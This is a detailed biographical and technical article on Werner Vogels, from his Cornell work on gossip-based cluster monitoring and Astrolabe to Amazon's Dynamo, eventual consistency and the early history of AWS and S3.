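# Werner Vogels: from Cornell distributed-systems research to Amazon CTO

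## Training and research at Cornell University, to 2004

Werner Vogels (born 3 October 1958 in Ermelo, the Netherlands) is a Dutch computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Amazon. He specializes in distributed systems, which are groups of networked computers that must keep working together when some of them fail. He spent ten years researching them at Cornell University in New York State, joined Amazon in September 2004 and became CTO in January 2005. Outside the company he is best known for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage over the internet, and for his blog and conference talks about how such systems work.

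After compulsory service in the Royal Netherlands Navy, Vogels studied radiology, both diagnosis and therapy, and from 1979 to 1985 he worked at the Antoni van Leeuwenhoek hospital, part of the Netherlands Cancer Institute. He finished a computer science course at The Hague University of Applied Sciences in June 1989. From 1991 to 1994 he was a senior researcher at INESC, a research institute in Lisbon, where he worked with Paulo Verissimo and Luis Rodrigues on group communication, software that delivers messages reliably to a set of machines even when some of them break down. Cornell's computer science department invited him as a visiting scientist in 1994, and he stayed for a decade as a research scientist.

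Vogels received his doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2003, under the supervision of Henri Bal and Andrew Tanenbaum. His thesis, *Scalable Cluster Technologies for Mission Critical Enterprise Computing*, is about how to expand the groups of computers that run the essential software of large businesses. Most of his Cornell papers are on the same subject, and he had been publishing on it for years by the time he received the degree.

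### Partial failure

When a single computer breaks down, everything on it stops at once, but in a distributed system one machine can fail while the others keep running. Researchers call this partial failure, and much of the field's difficulty comes from it. A machine that stops responding may have crashed, but it may also be overloaded or cut off by a broken cable, and the other machines cannot determine which with certainty by sending it messages.

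A system has to react when a machine stops responding, even if it can't tell whether the machine has failed. Suppose two machines have access to the disks of one database, and the second should take over if the first fails. If the second waits a minute, customers go without service for a minute, but if it waits only a second, it may take over from a machine that was merely slow, and then both write to the same data. Vogels, Dumitriu and colleagues (1998), in *The Design and Architecture of the Microsoft Cluster Service*, use the term "split brain" for a cluster (a group of computers managed and used as one resource) that has broken into two parts, each acting as owner of the same critical resource. To prevent this, Microsoft's service lets a part of the cluster keep working after a suspected failure if it holds more than half of the former members. A part with exactly half must include a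 tie-breaker machine that the members chose earlier. In a cluster of two, the survivor must own a particular shared disk.

How long a system should wait before declaring a machine failed depends on the machine's job. In *The Galaxy Framework for the Scalable Management of Enterprise-Critical Cluster Computing*, Vogels, van Renesse and Birman write that a false alarm about one of several identical web servers does little harm, because the system can easily undo its reaction. In a database that spreads its data over several machines, a false alarm sets off a reorganization of that data, which they call a disaster.

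To protect against failure, designers usually replicate data, keeping copies on several machines so that one failure does not lose it or make it unreachable. But a change to one copy leaves the others out of date. Designers can make the system wait until every copy has the change, or let the copies differ for a while. During Vogels's years at Cornell, his group moved considerably from the first approach toward the second.

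### Networks, files and clusters, 1995 to 2001

That group, led by established researchers, had been building software for reliable communication since the mid-1980s, before Vogels joined. A 1999 speaker's biography from NLUUG, the Dutch association of Unix users, lists him as one of the group's principal investigators and "one of the main architects" of a system called U-Net. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so this is better evidence of the role he claimed than of how the work was divided.

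U-Net, which dates from 1995, let programs exchange data with the network hardware without going through the operating system for each message. Vogels (2013) recalls in *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* that new networks of the time were fast, but individual messages took as long to arrive as over ordinary Ethernet because the operating system could not pass the speed on to programs. This hurt distributed systems in particular, since replication and recovery depend on many short messages. Vogels credits his co-author Thorsten von Eicken, then a young Cornell professor, with the wish to build practical, working systems, "a path that I followed as well". Looking back on his own work eighteen years later, he also says that U-Net heavily influenced a later industry standard.

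In a 1999 study he wrote alone, *File system usage in Windows NT 4.0*, Vogels measured how Windows machines used their files. He traced activity inside the operating system over a long period and compared the results with studies from 1985 and 1991. He found heavy-tailed distributions throughout, meaning that a few extreme values account for so much of the total that the average is a poor guide to the typical case.

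The work on Microsoft's cluster service is more relevant to Vogels's later work. Microsoft released the service in late 1997 with official support for two machines; when one failed, its programs restarted on the other. For *Scalability of the Microsoft Cluster Service*, Vogels, Dumitriu and colleagues ran it on 32 machines in 1998 to find what limited its growth. The weak point was the method for changing shared settings. A machine obtains a lock, sends the change to the other machines one at a time, waiting for each to answer, and then releases the lock. Every machine therefore receives all changes in the same order, but one slow machine delays the whole cluster. On an otherwise idle cluster of 32, the method completed six small updates a second; when the machines had other work, a single update could take up to a minute. Adding the 32nd machine took at least 227 sequential calls. Vogels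 and colleagues put the practical limit of the update method at 10 to 16 machines, and asked readers not to take this as criticism, since Microsoft had designed the service for two.

They also mentioned a "more radical approach" under development at Cornell, which would do without the queue. Galaxy, the 2001 system for managing all the clusters of a data center together, used this approach, called gossip, to track which machines were up across the whole center. It kept stricter agreement methods for the smaller clusters inside the center. Its designers aimed at thousands of machines and had tested 300 to 400, in what they called a limited setup. They reported that their research group used some of its cluster types daily, and that a major operating system vendor, which they did not name, had chosen Galaxy as the basis for its next cluster technology.

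Gossip let Galaxy monitor large clusters with far less communication than Microsoft's service needed. In Microsoft's service, every machine sent a signal to every other machine every 1.2 seconds and raised an alarm when another machine had been silent for 7.2 seconds. This took about 800 messages a second with 32 machines. Because the number grows with the square of the cluster's size, 1,000 machines would need more than 800,000 messages a second. Galaxy raised its alarm after about the same time, 7 to 8 seconds, in groups of up to a thousand machines, and kept the communication load below 1 percent.

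### How gossip spreads

In a gossip protocol, each machine regularly exchanges information with another machine chosen at random, so the information spreads without a central server. Researchers also call these protocols epidemic because the same mathematics describes how an infection spreads.

Suppose one of 10,000 machines holds a new piece of data. In each round, every machine that has the data sends it to one machine picked at random. At first, almost every message reaches a machine without the data, so the number of machines that have it doubles each round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Doubling from 1 to 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 rounds.

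Toward the end, the number of machines with the data stops doubling each round, because most messages go to machines that already have it. Once nearly all 10,000 are sending, each sender has a 1 − 1/10,000 chance of missing a given machine that still lacks the data. The chance that they all miss it is that figure to the power 10,000, which is about 0.37, or 1/e. Each late round therefore leaves about 37 percent of the remaining machines without the data, and reaching them all takes roughly ln(10,000), or 9.2, rounds. For n machines, the total is about log₂(n) + ln(n) rounds. That is roughly 23 rounds for 10,000 machines and 34 for a million, so a hundredfold increase in size adds about eleven rounds.

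The method is also hard to break, because if a message is lost, the data usually arrives a little later from another machine. In the Galaxy group's experiments with a quarter of all messages lost, it was "almost impossible to stop" an item from spreading once it had reached a few machines. However, the designer gives up certainty about timing and can calculate only the probability that every machine has the data by a given round, not a fixed deadline.

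The example doesn't show a second problem. If all 10,000 machines report on themselves, each one has to store 10,000 reports and keep passing them on. Storage on each machine grows in proportion to the number of machines, and total traffic grows with the square of that number. Gossip in this flat form would therefore run into the same trouble as Microsoft's signals, though later.

### Astrolabe

Astrolabe was the Cornell group's way around that limit. It is a monitoring system that gives administrators and programs information about the state of a large set of machines, such as how busy they are or where to find a nearby copy of a file. *Astrolabe*, a 2003 paper by van Renesse, Birman and Vogels, compares the system with DNS, the directory that turns internet names into addresses. Both arrange machines in a tree, but in DNS particular servers are responsible for each part of the tree, and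 a change takes at least tens of minutes to spread, more commonly days. Astrolabe has no such servers, and its designers aimed to spread changes in tens of seconds.

Every machine runs a small program called an agent. An administrator gives each agent a name such as /USA/Cornell/pc3, and these names alone define a tree of zones. The machine pc3 is a zone at the bottom, Cornell contains pc3 and the other machines there, USA contains Cornell, and the root contains everything. Each zone has a record of facts about itself, typically a few hundred or a few thousand bytes long. Programs write raw data only to the bottom records, and the agents compute every higher record from the records beneath it using queries in SQL, the standard database language.

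Suppose Cornell has three machines with loads of 2, 4 and 9, and MIT has one with a load of 8. Cornell's record then holds a mean load of 5 and a count of 3, and MIT's holds a mean of 8 and a count of 1. The query for the USA zone weights each mean by its count, (3 × 5 + 1 × 8) / 4, which gives 5.75, the true mean load of the four machines. Averaging the two means without weights would give 6.5.

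Summaries have to stay small, or the records near the root would grow too large. A query may count the machines that hold a certain file, or name one of them, but it may not list them all. A program can still find a copy of the file without the full list. It checks the record of its own zone first, then the one above, and climbs until it reaches a zone whose record names a machine with a copy. Because the search starts at the bottom, that copy is likely to be close by. Useful answers are often in the middle of the tree, and the root matters mainly when the search finds nothing lower down.

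Each machine's agent keeps only the records of the zones it belongs to and of those zones' siblings. With 390,625 machines and five children per zone, the tree has eight levels, so an agent holds 8 × 5 = 40 records, compared with 390,625 under flat gossip.

Agents spread the records by gossip. Every two to five seconds, in the usual configuration, an agent picks a sibling zone at random, contacts a machine there, and sends a list of the records it has, with their timestamps. The other agent compares the list with its own, sends back any newer records, and asks for any it lacks. Because data flows both ways, a machine with old data can catch up whether it starts the exchange or receives it, and updates spread faster than in the one-way example above. In a zone of many machines, a query selects a few, three by default, to gossip for the zone, and replaces any that fail. If agents receive no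 new record from a zone for long enough, they drop it from their lists, which is how Astrolabe registers a failure.

The largest deployment had 200 machines, which van Renesse and colleagues considered too few to judge how the system would scale, so most of their evidence comes from simulation. They simulated up to 390,625 machines and varied the shape of the tree. The number of rounds grew slowly with size, much as in flat gossip, though the tree was clearly slower. Wider zones made it faster but gave each agent more records to hold, 100 instead of 40 when each zone had 25 children. With a single representative per zone, crashes caused long delays. With three, the system slowed only a little when 15 percent of messages were lost or 8 percent of machines were down.

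To check the simulator, the researchers ran up to 126 agents on 63 real machines, in eight arrangements, at least a hundred times each. The measured times matched the simulated ones well, with outliers differing by no more than two rounds. This is good evidence for the simulator at this size, but the paper's larger claim, that Astrolabe could scale to "thousands and perhaps millions" of machines, goes more than three thousand times further. The simulations also assumed that messages are lost independently. On a real network, an overloaded router loses many at once, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects of message loss would then be worse.

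As a result, Astrolabe's information can be out of date. An agent's copy of a summary may lack the latest changes, and two people who read the same figure at the same moment may get different answers. A summary also does not describe any single instant, because its inputs have different ages. Astrolabe does guarantee that a change, or a later change to the same item, will eventually show up in every summary that depends on it. If changes stop, all copies come to agree. Van Renesse and colleagues call this eventual consistency, a term Vogels and others later used at Amazon to describe the storage system Dynamo.

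Figures can even run backwards. One agent may compute a mean load of 6.0 while another computes 5.0, because each has fresher data about a different part of the zone. Neither result is newer, so a reader may see the value jump back and forth. Astrolabe can optionally accept a new summary only if its oldest input is at least as recent as the newest input of the summary it replaces. The reader then sees steady progress, but has to wait for a completely new set of inputs, which the paper estimates takes 5 to 35 rounds for typical trees. At two to five seconds a round, the wait is between ten seconds and almost three minutes, so "tens of seconds" holds for only part of that range. The option also needs clocks that roughly agree. The team had already found that it could not rely on this as the system grew, and had dropped an earlier method of comparing dates for that reason.

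Astrolabe suits questions for which a slightly old answer is still useful, such as which servers are busy. It would be a poor place to store a bank balance, and it does not support the all-or-nothing transactions that a bank's database needs. Digital signatures keep out unauthorized machines, but an authorized machine that falsely reports an absurdly low load will distort a minimum all the way up to the root. The paper lists this as a known deficiency.

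Vogels's own part in Astrolabe is hard to isolate because he is the third of three authors and the paper does not specify each author's contribution. The basic technique was older. Researchers at Xerox had used randomized gossip in a directory service by 1987, and the gossip-based failure detector on which Galaxy drew came from van Renesse and two other colleagues in 1998. Vogels is first author of the two earlier papers in this line of work, the Microsoft study and Galaxy. His last Cornell papers turned to the web, including a 2003 paper with Christopher Ré on managing failures among web services, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp.

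### Reliable Network Solutions

Vogels, Kenneth Birman and Robbert van Renesse, who wrote the Astrolabe paper together, had founded Reliable Network Solutions in 1997. According to NLUUG, the company specialized in "solutions for very large-scale reliable distributed systems". The Galaxy paper describes its business as support for building industrial-strength systems on the results of Spinglass, the Cornell scalability project that produced the group's newer gossip protocols. The company held United States patents on monitoring the resources of a computer network and on multicast, the sending of one message to many receivers, both of which are close to what Astrolabe does.

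Vogels was vice president and chief technology officer of the company from 1999 to 2002, while remaining a research scientist at Cornell. His official biography, *Werner Vogels*, mentions such posts in companies that "handled the transition of academic technology into industry". He had therefore already been a CTO before he joined Amazon, at a firm that sold his research group's ideas.

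## Joining Amazon and the Dynamo storage system, 2004 to 2009

Vogels almost ignored Amazon's first approach, an invitation to give a talk about his research. He thought of the company as "a bookshop, a web server, and a database", he told Hughes (2026) in *Inside AWS At 20*. He went out of curiosity and found that commercial software did not work at Amazon's scale, so its engineers had to build everything themselves. By his account, they were very good at practical scaling, and the company hoped an academic would bring more structure to their system design.

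This is Vogels's own account, given more than twenty years later, but it fits his first job at Amazon, which he joined in September 2004 as director of systems research. According to a Deutsche Telekom profile, he became chief technology officer in January 2005 and vice president in March.

### The December 2004 failure

In December 2004, three months after Vogels arrived, Amazon had a failure involving one of its database vendors. Vogels later called it a "mishap" in an interview with Tom Killalea, who had joined Amazon in 1998, but he neither named the vendor nor described what happened. In *A Decade of Dynamo* (2017), on his blog All Things Distributed, he writes that Amazon was running Oracle's enterprise database in 2004 and that the database could not keep up with the company's growth, even with help from Oracle's experts. The vendor was therefore probably Oracle, although the post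 does not mention the December failure.

Amazon then reviewed how it used its relational databases, which keep data in tables and can combine several tables in one query. About 70 percent of operations fetched a single row by its key, and another 20 percent returned several rows from one table, so at most a tenth needed to combine tables. A key-value store, a simpler database that saves and fetches each item by a single name, could handle the 70 percent. Vogels told Killalea that the small items led to Dynamo and the large ones to S3, Amazon's storage service for files.

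Giuseppe de Candia (2017), in *Dynamo, Citus, and Tradeoffs in Distributed Databases*, recalls that Amazon's engineers could build a database with many features that also scaled, or a simple one that scaled because it did less. They chose the simple one because they needed it fast. Amazon was already splitting its software into separate services, each with its own data, and a service that handles only shopping carts rarely needs to combine tables.

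### How Dynamo spreads and copies data

Vogels and eight other Amazon employees presented the system at an operating systems conference in October 2007, and Vogels posted the full paper on his blog as *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). Programs use Dynamo through two commands, one that fetches the item stored under a key and one that stores a new version of it. Items are usually smaller than a megabyte.

Dynamo decides which machine holds an item by running the item's key through a hash function, a formula that turns any name into a random-looking number. The possible numbers form a ring, and each machine has a position on it. For example, a ring numbered 0 to 99 might have machines A at 10, B at 30, C at 50, D at 70 and E at 90. A cart whose key hashes to 5 belongs to the next machine clockwise, A, and if Dynamo keeps three copies, B and C hold the others. If a sixth machine joins at 20, it takes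 over some items from B, C and D, while A and E keep what they had. A simpler rule, such as dividing the hash by the number of machines and using the remainder, would assign about five items in six to a different machine.

In practice each machine has many positions on the ring, and powerful machines have more. When a machine fails, its load spreads over many others instead of landing on a single neighbor. Because the positions were random, adding a machine required slow scans of other machines' disks to collect its items. In the busy shopping season this took almost a day. The team later divided the ring into equal segments that a machine can copy as whole files.

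Engineers who run a Dynamo installation choose three numbers. N is the number of copies, W is the number of machines that must confirm a write before it counts as done, and R is the number that must answer a read. The required number of answers is called a quorum. A common setting at Amazon was N = 3, W = 2 and R = 2.

Suppose A and B confirm a change to the cart. A later read needs answers from two of the three machines, and only C might lack the change, so at least one answer includes it. In general, if W of N machines confirm a write and R machines answer a later read, at least R + W − N machines do both, here 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The two groups always overlap when R + W is greater than N.

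With a strict quorum, however, the customer's change fails if A and B are both down, because C alone cannot supply two confirmations. Amazon did not want to refuse changes to a cart, so Dynamo uses a "sloppy quorum", in which reads and writes go to the first three healthy machines on the ring. With A and B down, those are C, D and E. The stand-ins, D and E, each record which machine their copy is meant for and deliver it when that machine returns.

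The stand-ins can break the overlap. Suppose A and B come back, and a read arrives before D and E have passed the new cart to them. The read goes to A, B and C, and A and B answer first. Both have the old cart, so that is what the customer sees, even though R + W is still 4, which is more than the N of 3. The overlap is guaranteed only when the same three machines handle both the write and the read, and here five were involved. Dynamo then waits briefly for C's late answer and copies the newer version to A and B, so the next read will probably be correct.

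A stand-in may also fail before it delivers its copy, so machines that hold the same range of keys compare their data in the background. Each machine keeps a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which every hash summarizes the ones below it. If the top hashes of two machines match, so does their data. If not, the machines compare the next level down and follow only the branches whose hashes differ until they find the items to copy.

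### Conflicting versions

Dynamo accepts changes on both sides of a broken network, so two versions of an item can each contain changes that the other lacks. To detect this, Dynamo attaches to every version a vector clock, which lists how many updates each machine has handled. One version can replace another only if none of its counts is lower than the other's.

Suppose a customer's cart contains a book and a lamp. Machine A stored it, so its clock is [A:1]. The network then splits, separating A from machine B, and stand-ins on each side supply the missing confirmations. The customer removes the lamp, and the request reaches A, which stores a cart containing only the book and gives it the clock [A:2]. The customer then adds a pen, but this request reaches B, which has seen only the original cart. B stores a cart containing the book, the lamp and the pen and gives it the clock [A:1, B:1].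 The first version has the higher count for A and the second has the higher count for B, so neither can replace the other. Once the network recovers, a read returns both versions.

Dynamo cannot merge the two versions, because it treats their contents as meaningless bytes. The cart service merges them instead, keeping every item in either version and writing back a cart with the book, the lamp and the pen. The new clock, [A:3, B:1], supersedes both earlier ones. The merge keeps the pen but also brings back the deleted lamp, because the two lists don't show whether the customer removed the lamp from one version or added it to the other. The computing blog The Paper Trail points out in *Consistency and availability in Amazon's Dynamo* (2008) that losing an added item may mean losing a sale, whereas customers can easily delete an item again.

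### Gossip for membership

Each machine also keeps a record of which machines have joined and left the ring. Dynamo updates these records by gossip, the technique Vogels had worked on at Cornell. Every second, each machine reconciles its record with another machine's. Only an administrator can add or remove a machine, because most outages at Amazon were temporary and did not justify moving data around. Early designs also used gossip to agree on which machines were down. The team dropped this when it realized that each machine could rely on its own attempts to reach the others.

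Dynamo uses flat gossip, without the tree that Astrolabe used to organize machines. This worked well for a couple of hundred machines. The Dynamo paper says that scaling to tens of thousands would be difficult and suggests that a hierarchy could be a solution.

### Measured performance

One Amazon page could depend on more than 150 services, so a single slow service could delay the whole page. Amazon therefore set response-time targets that covered nearly every request. Dynamo typically had to complete 99.9 percent of a service's reads and writes within 300 milliseconds. An average would have hidden delays for customers with long histories, whose pages took the most work to personalize.

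In the peak season of December 2006, 99.9 percent of Dynamo requests finished within about 200 milliseconds, roughly ten times the average response time. For services that needed more speed, Dynamo could hold new data in memory and write it to disk later. This cut the 99.9th-percentile response time to a fifth at peak times, but a crash could lose recent changes. In a separate 24-hour comparison, letting the client's machine coordinate its own requests reduced the 99.9th-percentile response time for reads from 68.9 to 30.4 milliseconds.

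Over two years, applications received successful responses to 99.9995 percent of their requests, and Dynamo lost no data. These results come from live use, which is better evidence than the simulations behind Astrolabe. But for business reasons, Amazon published only aggregate information about its workloads and outages, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the failures were.

The team also counted conflicting versions in the shopping cart service for 24 hours. One version came back for 99.94 percent of requests, two for 0.00057 percent, three for 0.00047 percent and four for 0.00009 percent. These figures leave about 0.06 percent of requests unexplained. The Paper Trail counts that whole remainder as conflicts, or six requests in 10,000, but the listed conflicts come to about one in 90,000. The team found that conflicts increased because many programs, usually automated ones, wrote to the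 same item at once, not because of failures.

### "Eventually Consistent"

Vogels wrote separately about the general problem of copies of data that don't match. He posted a first version, *Eventually Consistent*, on his blog in December 2007 and later said he had written it in haste. The revision appeared in the October 2008 issue of *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software practitioners, and then on his blog that December. *Communications of the ACM* reprinted it in January 2009.

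The article defines consistency by what programs read after one of them changes an item. Under strong consistency, every later read returns the new value. Under weak consistency, some reads may return the old value for a while, a period Vogels calls the inconsistency window. Eventual consistency, which Astrolabe also provided, is a form of weak consistency. It sets no deadline for the copies to agree, but Vogels notes that if nothing fails, designers can calculate the longest possible window from factors such as network delays, load and the number of copies.

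He then lists guarantees that a designer can add to eventual consistency:

- Causal consistency: if one program tells another that it has changed an item, the second program will see the change.
- Read-your-writes consistency: a program always sees its own changes.
- Session consistency: a program sees its own changes for as long as its session with the storage system lasts.
- Monotonic reads: a program that has seen one value never sees an older one afterwards.
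- Monotonic writes: the system applies each program's changes in the order the program made them.

Vogels considers read-your-writes and monotonic reads the most desirable guarantees in practice. Astrolabe provided monotonic reads only with its slower option switched on; otherwise, its averages could revert to older values. Both guarantees are fairly easy to provide if a program always connects to the same server, though this makes it harder to spread the load and recover from failures.

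Vogels's case for accepting old values rests on the CAP theorem, which the Berkeley professor Eric Brewer presented in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. It implies that when a network splits, a system with shared data cannot both keep its copies consistent and keep serving everyone. Large systems have to expect splits, so their designers must choose between the two. A majority quorum keeps the data consistent, but machines on the smaller side must refuse requests from customers who can still reach them. Vogels argues that this is unacceptable for some applications, such as Amazon's shopping cart. His other reason is speed when many programs read and write at once. With many copies and R = 1, for instance, any one machine can answer a read.

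He also argues that eventual consistency is less unusual than it sounds. Many ordinary databases send changes to a backup after a delay and let programs read from that backup. In his notation this is N = 2, W = 1 and R = 1, so R + W is no greater than N and a read can miss the latest change. Visitors to a website will not notice the delay if the change reaches every copy before they load the next page. Vogels leaves it to the developers of each application to decide whether such delays are acceptable, and they need to know what their storage system guarantees.

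### Criticism and DynamoDB

Dynamo leaves application developers to merge conflicting versions of data. The Paper Trail objected in 2008 that merging code is tricky and error-prone, because there is often no right way to merge, and that nobody would want Dynamo to handle their bank account. It also acknowledged the main argument for the design, which is that the storage system lacks the application's information about what the data means.

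The Dynamo paper had already offered two answers. Amazon's applications were used to handling failures and inconsistencies, so moving them to Dynamo was relatively simple. Developers who did not want to write merging code could also let Dynamo keep the version with the latest timestamp, as the service that stored customers' session data did. The first answer may not apply to companies whose software assumes a conventional database, and the second discards one of the conflicting changes.

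Brooker (2025), a database engineer at AWS and a friend of several of the Dynamo paper's authors, criticizes the paper more broadly in *Dynamo, DynamoDB, and Aurora DSQL*. He finds its treatment of R + W > N confusing, because the formula suggests stronger consistency than the eventual consistency promised in the rest of the paper. He also thinks its claims about trade-offs have aged badly, including the claim that databases with full transaction guarantees tend to have poor availability. He agrees that this was true in the mid-2000s, but points out that better hardware, networks and replication methods now let strongly consistent systems keep working after losing an entire data center zone.

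Brooker accepts the theory behind the CAP argument but disputes its practical importance. A majority quorum keeps working for customers who can reach the larger side of a network partition, so the argument's importance depends on how often customers can reach only the smaller side. Vogels wrote in 2008 that partitions are infrequent.

One of Brooker's examples is DynamoDB, a database service that AWS launched in January 2012. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) write in *Amazon DynamoDB* that the service took most of Dynamo's name but "little of its architecture". It divides a table into partitions and keeps several copies of each in different data centers. The copies elect a leader, which handles every write and confirms it once a quorum has recorded it. Because all writes to an item go through one leader, applications have no conflicting versions to merge. Developers can read from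 the leader to get the latest value, or from any copy if an older one will do. A new leader must wait for a failed leader's term to run out before accepting writes. Brooker notes that, as an exception, tables shared between distant regions can still use eventual consistency and keep the last write.

Besides consistency, the new design addressed the difficulty of running Dynamo. Each Amazon team had to run its own installation and become expert in it, which Elhemali and colleagues describe as a barrier to adoption. Many engineers preferred S3 or SimpleDB, an earlier AWS database, because Amazon ran those for them, even when Dynamo suited their application better. In his 2017 post, Vogels describes DynamoDB as "based upon the original Dynamo design", but the two systems are more alike in their aims, growth in small steps and predictable speed, than in how they work.

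### Credit for Dynamo

The Dynamo paper has nine authors and does not specify who did what. The first eight names are in alphabetical order, from DeCandia to Vosshall, so being listed first is not evidence that DeCandia led the work. Vogels would come before Vosshall alphabetically but is listed last, a position that computer scientists often give to a senior colleague who oversaw a project. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank Pat Helland for contributing to the initial design and Robert van Renesse, Vogels's co-author at Cornell, for comments.

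Citus Data, the database company that published de Candia's 2017 article, introduced him as "the creator of Dynamo", and de Candia wrote of "my team at Amazon". Vogels credits "a small group of distributed systems experts" without saying whether he was one of them. None of these accounts ties a particular mechanism to Vogels. Amazon services were using Dynamo by about 2005, so the design dates from early in his time there. His Cornell group had studied gossip and eventual consistency, while the hash ring and vector clocks came from other researchers' published work. When he announced the paper, Vogels wrote that as far as he knew, Dynamo was the first production system to combine all these techniques. Vogels is not an author of the 2022 DynamoDB paper, though his Dynamo co-author Swaminathan Sivasubramanian is.

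## His part in building Amazon Web Services

Amazon had planned Amazon Web Services (AWS) before it hired Vogels in September 2004. Other people wrote the first proposals in 2003, and other engineers led work on its first two major services, S3 for storage and EC2 for renting virtual computers. Vogels became CTO while a team was building S3, took part in discussions of its design, and has explained it in public ever since. It is less clear how much of the design was his.

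### Amazon's move to separate services

AWS grew out of a change in how Amazon organized its own software. The shop began as one large program, Obidos, built on databases that every team's software used directly. Allan Vermeulen, an engineer who joined Amazon in 1999, told the cloud cost-management company CloudZero that if one team changed a table to record which customers had gift cards, it could break the software of every other team that used the table. He also said that teams adding clothing and electronics had to wait for each other's changes.

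In 1998, senior Amazon engineers wrote an internal paper proposing a system that could handle ten times as many orders. Programs would stop using the databases directly and instead send requests to services, each of which would manage its own data and answer through a fixed interface. Vogels, who joined Amazon six years later, credits these engineers with the idea. He published their paper on his blog, All Things Distributed, as *The Distributed Computing Manifesto* (2022).

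In *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 interview by the Microsoft database researcher Jim Gray, Vogels says that by 2001 Obidos could no longer grow, so Amazon moved to a service-oriented architecture, in which separate services own their data. By 2006 there were hundreds of services, and Amazon's home page called more than 100 of them. No service could read another's database. The team behind sales rank, which shows how popular a product is, could therefore replace its database without warning anyone, as long as other services could still send the same requests and get the same kind of answer.

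Vogels also described Amazon's approach to running these services as "You build it, you run it." The team that wrote a service also kept it running, instead of handing it to a separate operations department, as was traditional. Vogels argued that this improved quality because developers dealt with their software's problems every day and heard from the people who used it. He later joked to Killalea that a 4 a.m. alarm gives developers a good reason to fix a system.

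The interview made both practices widely known, but Vogels did not originate the ban on direct database access. The evidence includes the 1998 paper and Vermeulen's account of spending his first two or three years at Amazon on tools for splitting up the old program. The podcast Scaling DevTools also recounts a memo in which Steve Yegge, a former Amazon engineer, recalled that Jeff Bezos had ordered all teams to use service interfaces and threatened to fire anyone who refused. The origin of "You build it, you run it" is less clear. Vogels presented it to Gray as something Amazon already did, and told Killalea that the interview was one of the first times the company had talked about it. The phrase may be his, but he does not claim to have started the practice. When he says "we" about Amazon, he often includes decisions made before he joined, such as the change of direction in 2001.

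### The first plans for AWS

In July 2002, before it began renting out computers, Amazon released free tools that let outside developers use its product catalog, and called them Amazon.com Web Services. Vogels still meant these tools when he told Gray that AWS had about 150,000 developers. He now dates AWS from the launch of S3 on 14 March 2006, as in his 2016 blog post *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services*.

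The idea of renting out infrastructure took shape in 2003, and former employees disagree about whose idea it was. Benjamin Black, who ran a website engineering team, and his manager Chris Pinkham wrote a short paper proposing that Amazon standardize and automate its infrastructure. In Network World's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die*, Black recalls that they also saw that Amazon could sell it as a service. He says the story that Amazon wanted to rent out computers that stood idle outside the Christmas season is "totally false".

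Andy Jassy, then Bezos's technical adviser and later the head of AWS, gives a different account. In mid-2003 he looked into why software projects took so long and learned that engineers spent months building storage, databases and computing capacity from scratch. He and a few colleagues concluded that other companies probably had the same problem. Jassy set out a plan in a six-page memo that September, but Amazon could not find it when GeekWire (2026) asked for early documents. Jassy has also disputed the journalist Brad Stone's account of these years, including whether EC2 came out of Jassy's planning or began independently. Vermeulen remembers many meetings and hallway conversations rather than a single founding moment.

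Bezos approved the experiment with Amazon's infrastructure in 2004, and Pinkham returned to his native South Africa to set up an office in Cape Town. His team built EC2 there, largely independently of the engineers in Seattle. Willem van Biljon wrote the business plan and managed the product, and Christopher Brown was one of the original engineers. EC2 opened to its first customers in August 2006. Vogels has no role in the published accounts of its creation.

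His connection with S3 is closer, though the plan for it also predates his arrival at Amazon. Rahul Singh, one of the first AWS engineers, told GeekWire that on his first day, in January 2004, his manager handed him a plan for the storage service that Bezos had just approved. Vermeulen says that he proposed S3, wrote its six-page design, mostly in a Seattle pub, and then served as lead engineer while a small team built it in 2005. Both accounts can be true if Singh saw a plan for the product and Vermeulen wrote the technical design afterward. Vogels told Killalea that S3 came out of the storage review after the database failure of December 2004. Taken at face value, this conflicts with both accounts. The review may have shaped the design, but the project cannot have started there, because Bezos had approved it almost a year earlier.

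Vermeulen calls Bezos the "product manager" for S3 and says the team met with him twice a week for much of the project. He also describes long days with Jassy before the project began. CloudZero's condensed transcript of the interview does not mention Vogels. But Vogels told Killalea about a design meeting he attended with Vermeulen, and Killalea replied that he remembered the conversation. This exchange is good evidence that Vogels took part in the work, though not that he led it.

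### S3's ten principles

S3 stores objects, such as photographs or backup files, and fetches them over the internet by name. In its launch announcement, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), Amazon took the unusual step of listing ten principles behind the design. Several of them concern how to keep one machine from holding up the rest:

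- Decentralization: no central machine should limit the system's growth or stop it by failing.
- Autonomy: each component makes decisions from information it has locally.
- Controlled concurrency: operations should need little or no locking to keep them from interfering with each other.
- Failure tolerance: the system treats broken components as normal and keeps working.
- Symmetry: machines do the same job and need little or no individual setup.

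Most machines in a system that follows the S3 principles can carry on without waiting for a slow one, whereas in the Microsoft cluster that Vogels had tested at Cornell, one slow machine could delay all the others.

The remaining principles are asynchrony (the system makes progress under all circumstances), local responsibility (each component keeps its own data consistent), controlled parallelism (dividing work among many machines, for example during recovery), small building blocks, and simplicity.

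These ideas are close to Vogels's research, and he had told Hughes that Amazon wanted an academic to bring more structure to its designs. He also told Killalea that Amazon's engineers deliberately went back to fundamentals before building S3. He may have written the list, but the announcement names no author and quotes only one Amazon employee, Jassy. Other people at Amazon had similar ideas. Bezos wanted staff to be able to unplug an old rack of servers, wheel in an empty one and have S3 start using it, which requires symmetry and failure tolerance. Vermeulen says the team read a lot of academic work on distributed storage and used mostly well-known techniques.

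### A small interface and a growing system

At launch, customers could do little more than store, fetch, list and delete objects. Killalea recalls that this was controversial because the service seemed too bare. Vogels explains that Amazon could remove an unpopular feature from its shop, but AWS customers would build their businesses on whatever it offered. "APIs are forever", he says, meaning that AWS could not remove an interface once customers' programs depended on it. Starting with a small interface gave AWS less to keep supporting and let it learn what customers needed from how they used the service.

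The team still guessed wrong about some features. S3 launched with support for BitTorrent, a system for sharing files between users, but few customers used it. Fetching objects with ordinary web requests was far more popular, because it let any web page display a picture straight from S3. Vermeulen says the engineers had started with SOAP, a more elaborate standard for web services, before deciding that people just wanted to "put objects and get objects". S3 launched with support for both SOAP and ordinary web requests.

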